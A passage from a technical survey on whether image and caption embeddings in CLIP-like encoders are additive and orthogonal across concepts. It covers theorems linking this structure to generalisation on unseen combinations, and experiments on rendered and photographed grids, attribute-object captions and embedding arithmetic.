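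These conditions are much stronger than the condition for linear readout. In the earlier example, the blue square is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the red circle at (3, 2). These four embeddings can be read linearly but have no constant shift. The table gives the answers of widest-margin readouts, which leave as large a gap as possible on each side of the boundary, for the one combination missing from their training set.

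| Combination left out | Its colour | Its shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | correct | correct |
| Red square | wrong | correct |
| Blue circle | correct | wrong |
| Blue square | correct | tie |

An experimenter who happened to leave out the red circle would conclude that the encoder generalises perfectly.

### From stable readouts to constant shifts

When the data are linearly separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin boundary. The proof combines this known result with stability.

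Let f be the colour readout, a linear score scaled so that the training points nearest the boundary score +1 if they are red and −1 if they are blue. Let g be the shape readout, scaled the same way, with +1 for circles and −1 for squares. If the red circle is missing from the training set, the red square is the only red example, so it is the red point nearest the boundary and f equals +1 there. Each of the four combinations is the only example of its colour in one of the four training sets. By stability, f is the same function for all four sets, so it equals +1 on both red images and −1 on both blue ones. Changing the shape therefore has no effect on f, and by the same argument changing the colour has no effect on g.

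The widest-margin weight vector w is parallel to the shortest line between the two classes. Without the red circle, this line runs from the red square to some point P on the segment between the blue square and the blue circle. Without the blue circle, it runs from the blue square to some point Q on the segment between the red square and the red circle. Both lines correspond to the same step, 2w/‖w‖², so

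red square − P = Q − blue square, or P + Q = red square + blue square.

Applying g to both sides gives g(P) + g(Q) = −2, because the two squares contribute −1 each. On either segment, g is never below −1 and equals −1 only at the ends where the squares are. P must therefore be the blue square and Q the red square, so changing blue to red shifts the square by 2w/‖w‖². The same argument gives the same shift for circles, so the grid is additive.

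The shift from square to circle leaves f unchanged, so it is orthogonal to w. Since w is parallel to the shift from blue to red, the two shifts are orthogonal.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for sets of 1 + k combinations. The proof also holds for the larger sets because some of them consist of every blue combination and a single red one. Every combination is again the only example of its value in some permitted set.

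Conversely, if a binary grid is additive with orthogonal shifts, readouts trained on any permitted set satisfy all three conditions. By Pythagoras' theorem, every red point is at least the length of the colour shift away from every blue point, and two images that differ only in colour are exactly that far apart. Any training set that contains such a pair yields the same boundary. The grid has 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so a set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must contain both members of at least one pair.

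Additivity without orthogonality does not guarantee that a classifier generalises to unseen combinations. In the earlier grid, whose constant shifts meet at 45 degrees, the blue shapes are at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the red ones at (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the training set lacks the red square at (1, 1), the maximum-margin colour boundary passes through that point.

### How many dimensions the concepts need

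Suppose that linear readouts can classify all combinations of k concepts correctly. Uselis and colleagues prove that the embedding then has at least k dimensions, regardless of the number of values. They pick two values of each concept, which leaves 2ᵏ combinations and one flat boundary per concept. In d dimensions, k flat boundaries create at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k. If d is smaller than k, this total is below 2ᵏ. Three lines in a plane, for example, create at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three concepts.

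No higher bound is possible in general, because k dimensions can be enough. If each concept has its own axis, with value number c at position c, then a readout that gives value j the score 2jc − j² = c² − (j − c)² always scores the true value highest. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions therefore need only three dimensions, although an additive set of that size can span 28.

The low bound applies when a readout only has to rank the true value first. Uselis and colleagues also examine a stricter case, in which each readout gives one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch. For k concepts with n values each, this requires at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. An embedding of 512 numbers could then represent at most 56 concepts with ten values each, or five concepts with a hundred values each. Two-level scores also make the embeddings additive for the purposes of the readouts,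 because replacing each embedding with its additive approximation changes none of the scores.

Both bounds apply to concepts that can occur in any combination. They don't limit how many words a model can recognise, because most of the things a caption could mention are absent from any given picture.

### How realistic the conditions are

Uselis and colleagues prove their theorem for concepts with two values and adopt the version for more values as a natural extension, without proof. The extension does follow if the three conditions hold for every choice of two values per concept, with a separate readout for each pair of values. Any two contexts then lie in a common binary grid, so the shift between two colours must be the same in both. But the usual single softmax readout over ten colours is not equivalent to 45 separate readouts for pairs.

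The frozen encoder creates a larger gap between theory and practice. CLIP's encoder is trained once, on one collection of images, while the theorem compares readouts retrained on many sets. A text probe is not retrained, and its weights come from a caption rather than from a widest-margin fit. The theorem also describes what the embeddings must look like if generalization succeeds, but doesn't explain why training would produce an encoder that generalizes. Uselis and colleagues offer some evidence on that point from synthetic experiments with standard classification losses, where additive and orthogonal structure did emerge, especially with many concepts.

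The proof relies mainly on stability. Without it, readouts can be perfect while the embeddings are far from additive, and adding more values doesn't help. Uselis and colleagues construct two-dimensional examples with 8 and 14 values per concept, in which the boundaries create 64 and 196 regions. Some regions can be made arbitrarily thin without causing any errors, and no additive set of embeddings fits. The proof needs only that the boundary stay in the same place, although the stability condition is stated in terms of probabilities. Given unlimited training on separable data, gradient descent pushes every probability towards 0 or 1.

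Real readouts are never exactly stable, and the theorem does not bound the error when stability is only approximate. A small example suggests that departures from stability and from additivity shrink together. In it, the blue square is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the red circle at (1.1, 1), which is 0.1 from its additive position. Depending on which combination is missing from training, either boundary can tilt by up to 6 degrees, and the shape boundary crosses the grid at horizontal positions between 0.45 and 0.55. Uselis and colleagues leave a general bound to future work. They also point out that the theorem is about the worst case, since its conditions must hold for every permitted training set. Success on the random training sets used in experiments is therefore weaker evidence of additivity.

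Scaling embeddings to length one also prevents concepts with three or more values from being exactly linear. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so the embeddings for small, medium and large can't all lie on one line. They must lie on an arc, which takes at least one more dimension. Two-valued concepts avoid this problem, because the corners of a rectangular box all lie on one sphere. In synthetic experiments by Uselis and colleagues, restricting embeddings to a sphere raised the number of dimensions needed by roughly one in total. A short arc is nearly straight, so a concept that moves the embedding only a little can still look linear.

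We can therefore reasonably expect real models to be partially additive. CLIP-like models often fail on unusual combinations of familiar concepts, so they don't satisfy the theorem's premise of perfect transfer, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that their embeddings are perfectly additive. A graded version of the theorem would imply that encoders with a higher additive fit generalise better, and measurements do show this correlation.

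### Similar arguments for language models

Researchers on language models have used both kinds of argument. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats next-word prediction as a choice governed by hidden two-valued concepts, such as whether a ruler is male or female. If the model's log-odds for a concept don't depend on the values of the other concepts, then the vectors from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man" must be parallel, but only in the subspace spanned by contexts that leave the concept open. The reasoning is close to that of Trager and colleagues, with words in place of captions and contexts in place of images.

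Jiang and colleagues consider matching log-odds too strict an assumption for real language, and in their simulations linear structure appeared even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random. They therefore add an argument based on gradient descent. With the context embeddings fixed and a simplified loss, all pairs of words that differ in the same concept lead to the same maximum-margin problem, so training turns their difference vectors towards the same direction. Unlike the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, this result is about training. But its conclusion is weaker, because parallel difference vectors can have different lengths, and additivity requires the vectors to be equal.

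### What minimising a contrastive loss guarantees

These premises matter because additive embeddings are not the only way to minimise the contrastive loss. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) studies the sigmoid loss with a trainable scale and bias, as in SigLIP. Assuming that each image matches exactly one caption, it proves that embeddings can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero whenever every matched pair scores higher than every mismatched pair. For the softmax loss, it is enough that each image's own caption scores higher with it than any other caption does. Real SigLIP models come close to the stricter condition. In one base-size model tested on ImageNet, 95% of matched pairs scored above 0.038 and 95% of mismatched pairs scored below 0.018.

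This condition contains no information about concepts. Suppose the embeddings of the four coloured shapes form a square in which changing the colour produces the same shift for both shapes, and changing the shape produces the same shift for both colours. Swapping the embeddings of the red square and the red circle, along with those of their captions, leaves the set of matched and mismatched scores unchanged, so the loss under one-to-one matching is also unchanged. But the shift from blue to red for squares is now at right angles to the shift for circles.

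Older results, which Bangachev and colleagues review, are even less favourable to additivity. If the embedding space has more dimensions than there are pairs, the softmax loss is lowest when all the image embeddings are equally far apart. For a grid of ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions, that arrangement has an additive fit of about 0.03, no better than random vectors. These results don't describe SigLIP 2, because it has far more pairs (roughly 10 billion) than dimensions (roughly 1,000). *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) also describes the optimum of several losses, including the sigmoid loss, in terms of the similarities of matched and mismatched pairs.

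Linear structure must therefore come from something other than the loss, such as the way captions overlap. The caption "red", for example, matches every image of a red object. For the sigmoid loss to approach zero with such captions, the embedding of "red" must score every red image above every other image. That makes it a perfect text probe, but linear readout doesn't imply additivity. If training also pushed the scores towards two fixed levels, one for matches and one for mismatches, the image embeddings would be additive in the directions spanned by the caption embeddings.

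*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding et al., 2026) directly analyses overlapping captions for nested categories. In its model, the caption of a labrador photograph may be "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Nguyen and colleagues hold the image embeddings fixed and find the text embeddings that minimise a linear contrastive loss. The optimal embedding of "dog" points in the direction of the average dog image embedding minus the average at the root of the hierarchy. A factor vector is computed in almost the same way, which gives a reason for text probes and factor vectors to point in similar directions. They also obtain a similar result for CLIP's softmax loss if a strong enough penalty keeps the text embeddings short. They use the penalty instead of scaling the embeddings to length one, which would make the problem much harder to solve.

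This explanation takes the structure of the image embeddings as given, and some of that structure is present before training. To test for a hierarchy of categories, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often an unrelated category was at least as similar to a category such as "dog" as the kinds of dog were. This happened 76% of the time for random vectors, 27% for raw pixels, 28% for an untrained image encoder and 3% for CLIP's trained image encoder. Text embeddings showed the hierarchy only after training.

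## Experiments on rendered images with every combination of shape, colour and position

A set of computer-rendered images can contain every combination of its concepts exactly once. In such a set, squares come in the same colours, sizes and positions as hearts, so averaging the embeddings of all the squares cancels everything except their shape. Collections of photographs lack this balance. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that most never occur. Even "melted apple" and "tiny seat" are rare or absent. *Not Only Text*, a paper on image embeddings, also cites noise and sparsity as obstacles to this kind of analysis.

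### Three complete grids

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), the simplest of the common test sets, shows one flat white shape at a time. It contains squares, ellipses and hearts in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, which makes 737,280 images. For a 2026 survey of pretrained encoders, Uselis and colleagues added ten colours, kept ten positions along each axis and used only orientations below 90 degrees. A quarter turn leaves a square unchanged, so a wider range would have given identical images different labels.

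PUG-Animal is more realistic. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as part of a family of photorealistic image sets rendered for testing vision models. It shows animals in places such as a boxing ring, an opera house and the ocean floor, with skins that look like grass, asphalt or sky. Few of these combinations can have occurred in any encoder's training data.

The survey uses a version of MPI3D that consists of photographs rather than rendered images. Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, photographed physical objects in over a million combinations of seven concepts, and also simulated the same set-up. Uselis and colleagues used the photographs but kept only some of the positions.

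| Image set, as used in the survey | Concepts and numbers of values | Images | Dimensions an additive set can span after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 | 43 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal axis 10, vertical axis 10 | 64,800 | 33 |
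| PUG-Animal | background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 | 134 |

These grids are so large that an additive decomposition of random vectors would have an expected R² below 0.004 on all three. A high additive fit therefore can't come from having too few images.

### How much of the embeddings adds up

Uselis and colleagues tested 28 encoders, all vision transformers. Twenty learned from image-text pairs: two OpenAI CLIP models, three from the open reproduction OpenCLIP, seven from MetaCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, and eight from SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The other eight belong to DINO, a family of encoders from Meta that learn from images alone by matching their outputs for different views of the same picture. As a baseline, they used an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 with random weights.

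Uselis and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the span of trained probes, whitened them, and found an additive fit of 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained encoders. The untrained encoder scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the image set, and every trained encoder beat it on every set. But on the set where the untrained encoder scored 0.42, the trained encoders scored at most about 0.2 higher, so most of the additive fit on that set was present without training.

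The scores were similar across the model families, including DINO. The DINO encoders were trained without captions, so the proof by Trager and colleagues, which starts from the probabilities of captions, can't explain DINO's additive structure. The argument from generalization to unseen combinations doesn't depend on captions and applies to any encoder with linear readouts.

### What the other half may be

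In dSprites, the six labels determine every pixel, and each combination has only one image. The unexplained variance must therefore come from interaction between the concepts, not from lighting, background or noise.

The images themselves should produce some interaction between factors. A small heart differs from a small square in fewer pixels than a large heart does from a large square, so the embedding shift between the two shapes may be shorter at small sizes. Rotating a heart also changes an image differently from rotating an ellipse. Visibility may also matter. In the survey, Uselis and colleagues compared the PUG-Animal images that fitted the additive decomposition best and worst in SigLIP 2. The best-fitting images were generally clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to make out.

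The measurement probably adds to the shortfall. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, so it amplifies small irregularities in directions where the embeddings hardly vary. The result also depends on the probes that define the projection. R² rose when Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on more of the grid, and it rose most as the training set approached the full grid. The ranking of the encoders stayed the same.

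Uselis and colleagues also looked for a pattern in what remained after they subtracted the factor vectors. The remaining variance was spread over many directions, with none dominant, so they concluded that it had no simple structure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because whitening limits the variance in every direction to 1, so the remaining variance would be spread out even if the interactions were highly regular. The 49 probes for dSprites span at most 49 dimensions. If they span all 49 and R² is 0.5, the remainder has a total variance of 24.5, and no direction can account for more than about 4% of it.

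Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, instead measure the share of an embedding's total variance that a linear function of the concept labels explains, without projecting onto probes. On dSprites and MPI3D, training reduced this share but made the concepts easier to read with linear probes. The probes' R² was 0.16 for an untrained encoder and 0.42 for a trained one on dSprites, and 0.61 and 0.85 on MPI3D.

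The reason seems to be that an untrained encoder's embeddings vary in so few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variance is spread across. It was at most 3.8 for the untrained encoders and 8.7 to 16.6 for the trained ones. A few concepts that change many pixels can account for most of the variance in four dimensions, whereas a trained encoder also represents many other things. The comparison is somewhat fragile because the sign of the difference depended on the label coding in two of the six pairings of encoder and image set. Still, the survey's finding that training increases additivity applies to the part of the embedding that probes use and may not hold for the whole embedding.

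### Angles between concepts

The evidence for cross-concept orthogonality is clearer, and it doesn't depend on probes or whitening. In the survey by Uselis and colleagues, the average absolute cosine between factor vectors of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders (about 84 degrees) and 0.32 in the untrained one (about 71 degrees). They found the same pattern when they restored all 32 by 32 positions in dSprites.

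The untrained encoder's higher cosine is partly due to its few effective dimensions, since unrelated directions are more alike in fewer dimensions. The participation ratios from Kutluozen and colleagues allow a rough correction, although they come from different checkpoints. By this estimate, unrelated directions would have an average cosine of at least 0.4 in the untrained encoders and 0.2 to 0.3 in the trained ones. Both measured values are below these chance levels, but the trained encoders' value is further below, at about half the chance level. Training therefore seems to separate the concepts as well as spread the embeddings out.

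Within a concept, the average cosine similarity was 0.53 to 0.55. If the values of every concept were equally distinct, centring alone would give an average of 0.19 on dSprites, 0.26 on PUG-Animal and 0.37 on MPI3D. The measured similarity is well above these averages, so the values of at least some concepts must lie close to a line.

### Line or plane

To identify these concepts, Uselis and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among each concept's factor vectors. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the six sizes in dSprites need only one component out of a possible five, so they lie close to a straight line. Vertical position also follows a nearly straight path. The ten orientations form a gently curved path that fits in a plane. The ten settings of MPI3D's vertical axis need four components. Ordered concepts typically need four or fewer, and often only one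 or two.

The factor vectors for ten colours could span nine dimensions, but in DINOv3 the factor vectors of a dSprites concept typically fit into three or fewer. In a plot of squares at one height, changing the colour from orange to blue shifts the embedding in nearly the same direction at different sizes and horizontal positions. However, a pixel's colour is only three numbers, so an encoder could represent colour in few dimensions without having learned anything about it.

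Concepts without a natural order, such as PUG-Animal's 68 animals and 64 backgrounds, need more components. Uselis and colleagues suggest that such a concept may combine several simpler attributes. For each PUG-Animal concept, the share of variance explained by a given number of components was almost identical in CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, so the number of dimensions seems to depend more on the concept than on the encoder.

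For shape, the count on dSprites can reveal little, because the factor vectors of three shapes lie in a plane in any encoder. It can only show whether they lie close enough to a line for one component to explain 95% of the variance. This could happen if two of the shapes were so alike that the distance between them was only about a quarter of their distance to the third, or if one shape lay almost exactly between the other two. Squares, ellipses and hearts have no obvious order, so the expected count is two.

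Finding a plane for these three shapes would therefore not show that encoders have a "shape plane". MPI3D's six object shapes are a better test because they can span up to five dimensions. The survey's general result is that unordered concepts aren't strictly low-dimensional, which suggests that each new kind of shape can add its own direction.

### Probes on unseen combinations

The theory links additive, orthogonal embeddings to success on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on a random 10% of the combinations and found that accuracy on unseen ones was higher for encoders with a higher additive fit. This was true of all three image sets, and the untrained encoder had the lowest fit and the lowest accuracy.

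The correlation persisted as the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D once most encoders were close to perfect. It also appeared on PUG-Animal when caption embeddings, such as that of "A picture of a small object", replaced the trained probes.

Training on 10% of dSprites is a fairly easy test, because any two values, such as red and heart, still occur together in at least 180 training images on average. PUG-Animal is harder because it has only nine images for each pairing of an animal with a background. With 10% of its images used for training, about 39% of those pairings are absent from the training set.

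### Withholding whole pairs

The 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues uses a stricter test with two concepts that have n values each. In training, each value of one concept is paired with only k values of the other. With three shapes, three colours and k = 2, the network trains on only six of the nine pairs. Other properties, such as position, vary freely.

They first trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with a separate linear readout for each concept. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on pairs seen in training but fell sharply on new ones. For example, digit recognition fell by about 78% on handwritten digits in different colours. In each image set, accuracy on at least one concept fell much less, by 3% to 17%. The networks had apparently relied on the easier concept and neglected the other.

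Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy on new pairs remained 60% to 80% lower. Most of these runs used k = 1, where each shape comes in only one colour, so this result was almost inevitable. A run on MPI3D with k = 2 was a fairer test, and more images of the same pairs didn't help there either.

Adding new pairs did help, and it changed the geometry of the features. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

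| Share of pairs in training | Features | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | linear probes read the concepts with under 80% accuracy | at chance |
| 25% to 75% | probes read the concepts almost perfectly; additivity begins to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | additive fit above 0.8; concepts nearly orthogonal | above 90% on most image sets |

In the middle phase, probes trained on every pair show that the features contain all the information needed, but the network's own readouts still make many mistakes on new pairs. Features from which the concepts can be read are therefore not enough for generalization. The high additive fit in the last phase shows that ordinary training can produce strongly additive features when the data cover most combinations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the checkpoint of each network that had the highest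 accuracy on the test pairs.

Additive embeddings would need much less data. Suppose the training pairs are red circle, blue circle, blue square, green square, green triangle and red triangle. Each pair shares a colour or shape with the next, so every shift between colours or between shapes can be calculated from the embeddings. The embedding of the missing red square is that of the red circle plus the difference between the blue square and the blue circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that k = 2 is enough for any number of values if the embeddings are exactly additive and the factor vectors are sufficiently independent. For ten digits in ten colours, 20 pairs would determine the other 80.

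They used this result to test four pretrained encoders: CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a DINO ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. They estimated factor vectors from two pairs per value and used them to classify images of the remaining pairs. All four encoders recognised PUG-Animal backgrounds with over 90% accuracy, and all were nearly perfect on colour in MPI3D but worse on shape. CLIP did best on colour tasks, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size, orientation and animals. In pretrained encoders, a change of colour thus seems closer to a constant shift in the embedding than a change of shape does.

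They also trained probes on larger shares of the pairs. The next table gives the accuracy on a set of irregular shapes that they designed to be hard to tell apart. The first number in each cell is for a linear probe and the second is for a small network with two hidden layers.

| Encoder | 25% of pairs | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
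| DINO ResNet-50 | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

DINOv2 leads at every level, so training on captions gives CLIP no advantage on these shapes. Nonlinear probes do better than linear ones at 93%, so the embeddings contain transferable information about the concepts that linear probes don't recover.

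### Whether additivity causes generalization

The survey's correlation across encoders doesn't establish that additivity improves generalization. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because the additive fit and the accuracy depend on the same probes. A badly trained probe makes more errors and can also bring irrelevant directions into the projection, which lowers R². The encoders also differ in size and training data, and either could improve both scores. The 28 encoders come from a handful of families, so they aren't independent cases.

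Accuracy and additive structure can also change separately. Kutluozen and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3 on cartoon scenes. From the smallest to the largest, the R² of linear probes rose from 0.855 to 0.914, but the share of the embedding's variance explained by the concepts fell from 0.257 to 0.169. They also ran a simulation in which they trained small networks to output two hidden numbers. Removing a penalty on large weights reduced the explained share from 0.99 to 0.78, but the readout remained perfect and results on out-of-distribution inputs were just as good. An encoder can evidently add much non-additive variation without harming the readout. These shares refer to the whole embedding, so they don't contradict the survey, which covers only the part that probes use.

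The 2025 experiments are closer to a causal test because Uselis and colleagues controlled the training data, but training on more varied pairs could have improved additivity and accuracy independently. A direct test would make one encoder's embeddings more or less additive while keeping each concept equally readable, and compare how well probes transfer to new pairs. The theory gives good reason to expect an effect, but a correlation between models doesn't measure its size.

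### From flat shapes to photographs

These encoders trained on web images, which are very different from a coloured heart on a plain background. The survey's results don't depend on the images being rendered, because the additive fit for the MPI3D photographs is in the same range as for the other two sets. But MPI3D shows one object at a time in a controlled set-up, and PUG-Animal, the most varied of the three, has only four labelled concepts.

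A direction estimated in one kind of picture may also work less well in another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their cartoon scenes in two styles, with the same layout of people and animals, and trained linear probes to read each figure's position from DINOv3's patch vectors. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style, but 0.65 when they applied the probes to the other style, even after centring each style separately. For an untrained encoder, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23, so training produced position directions that partly carry over between styles.

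Results on simple images may even understate how much training contributes. An untrained encoder does well on dSprites because a few concepts control nearly all the pixels, which is not true of photographs. Kutluozen and colleagues tested encoders on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They compared the variance explained by the attributes with the most that any 40 directions could explain. The attributes reached 28% to 36% of that maximum in trained encoders but only 7% to 11% in untrained ones, whereas untrained encoders had the advantage on dSprites and MPI3D.

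## Tests on photographs and captions labelled with attributes and objects

Trager and colleagues began with captions because a set of captions can cover every combination of attribute and object more easily than a collection of photographs can. They made the captions from the labels of two photograph collections and embedded them with CLIP ViT-L/14. MIT-States covers 245 objects and 115 adjectives, with labels such as "rusty bucket" and "diced fruit". UT-Zappos covers 12 kinds of shoe in 16 materials.

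### Sums in place of captions

The usual way to label a MIT-States photograph with CLIP is to compare it with all 28,175 captions of the form "an image of a rusty bucket". If the caption embeddings are additive, a caption's score with an image embedding v splits into three parts:

e(rusty bucket) · v = mean · v + u(rusty) · v + u(bucket) · v.

The mean adds the same amount to every score, so the highest-scoring pair consists of the highest-scoring adjective and the highest-scoring object. Finding it takes 360 vectors (115 for adjectives and 245 for objects) instead of 28,175, one for each pair. For comparison with the factor vectors, Trager and colleagues also embedded captions that name only an adjective or only an object, such as "image of a rusty object". The table gives the accuracy on pairs, attributes and objects.

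| Vectors compared with each photograph | MIT-States: pair / attribute / object | UT-Zappos: pair / attribute / object |
|---|---|---|
| Whole captions | 7.7% / 16.2% / 47.8% | 12.4% / 17.1% / 55.7% |
| Captions naming one concept | 10.0% / 19.3% / 49.3% | 8.4% / 10.3% / 51.0% |
| Factor vectors | 11.5% / 21.4% / 50.8% | 10.8% / 19.2% / 55.3% |

Factor vectors did better than captions naming one concept on all six measures, so averaging the embeddings of many rusty things gives a better direction for "rusty" than embedding the word with a placeholder.

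On MIT-States, the factor vectors also perform better than the caption embeddings they approximate. If the caption embeddings were exactly additive, both would give the same answers, so exact additivity can't explain the improvement. Averaging probably helps by reducing chance variation in individual caption embeddings. Many of the 28,175 captions describe implausible combinations, and a few of them will score unusually high with any given photograph. Results in *Not Only Text* fit this explanation. Caption factor vectors improved results on MIT-States when every combination was a candidate, but made them worse when the candidates were only the pairs that occur in the dataset.

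On UT-Zappos, which has only 192 captions, pair accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. If attribute and object errors were independent, the whole captions would get 17.1% × 55.7% = 9.5% of pairs right. They did better, perhaps because they encode which materials go with which shoes, something an additive set can't express.

The caption embeddings are far from exactly additive. The average squared distance between them is about twice their variance, so on MIT-States, an error of 0.23 and an average squared distance of 0.78 give an R² of roughly 0.41. On UT-Zappos, the corresponding figures of 0.16 and 0.58 give 0.45. These conversions are rough, since the same calculation for an untrained encoder on UT-Zappos gives a negative R², which is impossible for a best fit. But more than half of the variance seems to come from interaction between attribute and object, and discarding it reduces accuracy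 little or not at all, as one would expect from the independence theorem.

### Phrases with a meaning of their own

The discarded interaction can contain a phrase's second meaning, such as "greenhouse" for "green house". With the additive approximation, Stable Diffusion drew green-coloured houses, because the "green" vector averages over several kinds of object. Trager and colleagues also estimated "green" from houses alone, by subtracting the average embedding for houses in all five colours from the embedding of "green house". Adding more of this vector made the pictures look more like greenhouses. The direction for "green" therefore depends on which contexts are averaged.

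Sets of captions that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" also fitted an additive decomposition measurably worse than similar sets with ordinary meanings.

Factor vectors also have some use outside the set of captions that produced them. Trager and colleagues combined colour vectors from one set with object vectors from another that shared no colours or objects with it, and Stable Diffusion drew the intended combinations after they doubled the object vectors. Adding a vector for a place worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano". These pictures are only indirect evidence about embeddings, because Stable Diffusion needs the text encoder's output for every token, and the researchers did the arithmetic on those outputs rather than on the single vector that CLIP compares with images.

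### Averaging out a spurious attribute

A classifier can reach a high average accuracy by relying on a spurious attribute, which tends to accompany the right answer but doesn't determine it. Waterbirds, a standard test for this, shows land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Researchers use CelebA the same way, with blond or dark hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and the usual measure is the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group.

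Trager and colleagues wrote captions pairing each of two kinds of bird with each type of background, then averaged the embeddings of each bird's captions. Both averages contain the same mixture of backgrounds, so if bird and background contribute additively to an embedding, the background has no effect on the choice between the two averages.

On CelebA this cut the gap from 14.9 points to 1.6. An earlier method by Chuang and colleagues (2023), which projects the spurious directions out of the captions and then calibrates the projection, left a gap of 10.1 points. On Waterbirds the gap fell from 39.1 points to 23.3, but the earlier method did better, at 15.7. Averaging can cancel only the backgrounds that the researcher writes into the captions. The word "waterbird" contains "water", which may explain why much of the gap remained.

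### Retrieval by arithmetic

Vector arithmetic can also combine images with text. DeepFashion2 contains photographs of particular garments, and the task is to find one garment in a setting that a sentence describes, given five example photographs of it. For a shirt, Trager and colleagues computed the query as

text("a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch") − average image of shirts + average image of this shirt.

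The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The arithmetic scored 37.0 without training. PALAVRA, a method by Cohen and colleagues (2022) that trains a new word for each garment, scored 28.4, and the sentence alone scored 17.6.

Without the subtraction, the score was only 22.1. Both averages are image embeddings, so the modality gap cancels in their difference. The method therefore requires only that differences between image embeddings match differences between text embeddings. The test is small (221 photographs of 50 garments), but the advantage over PALAVRA is much larger than the roughly one-point variation between random choices of example photographs.

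### From the sphere to a flat space and back

Captions are an easy test because shared words can make their embeddings roughly additive even before training, as *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) also reports. Photographs share no words, so they are a better test of what the encoder has learned, but they are noisier and lack many combinations of attributes and objects.

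*Not Only Text* introduces a method for this setting, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings (GDE). A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface, and the method treats embeddings of length one as points on a sphere. It has five steps:

1. Find the centre μ, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared angle to the embeddings.
2. Flatten the sphere around μ. Each embedding at angle θ from μ becomes a vector of length θ in the tangent plane, the flat space that touches the sphere at μ. The vector points along the geodesic from μ to the embedding. A map of the Earth centred on the North Pole, with correct distances from the pole, works the same way.
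3. For each attribute-object pair, take a weighted average of its photographs' flat vectors. A photograph gets more weight if it is more similar to the pair's caption, which reduces the effect of noisy images.
4. Average the pair vectors that share an attribute to get that attribute's vector, and do the same for objects.
5. Add an attribute vector and an object vector, even if no photograph shows that pair. Map the sum v back to the sphere with cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖.

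The resulting vectors act as class vectors, as captions do in zero-shot classification. Averaging is necessary. In plots of the four Waterbirds groups, the embeddings formed a rough parallelogram when averaged over 30 photographs per group, but not with a single photograph per group.

To test the method on unseen pairs, *Not Only Text* measures the area under a curve that plots accuracy on pairs seen in training against accuracy on unseen pairs. The curve is made by varying a bonus added to the scores of unseen pairs, which raises accuracy on those pairs and lowers it on seen ones. The area can't exceed the product of the best seen and best unseen accuracies, so even accuracies of 30% and 45% allow at most 13.5%. The table gives results when the candidates are only pairs that occur in the dataset.

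| Source of class vectors | UT-Zappos, CLIP ViT-L/14 | MIT-States, CLIP ViT-L/14 | UT-Zappos, SigLIP | MIT-States, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole captions | 4.4% | 11.1% | 24.6% | 22.2% |
| Captions, flat averages | 4.0% | 8.2% | – | – |
| Captions, GDE | 6.4% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Photographs, flat averages | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Photographs, GDE | 13.9% | 8.6% | 24.7% | 11.9% |

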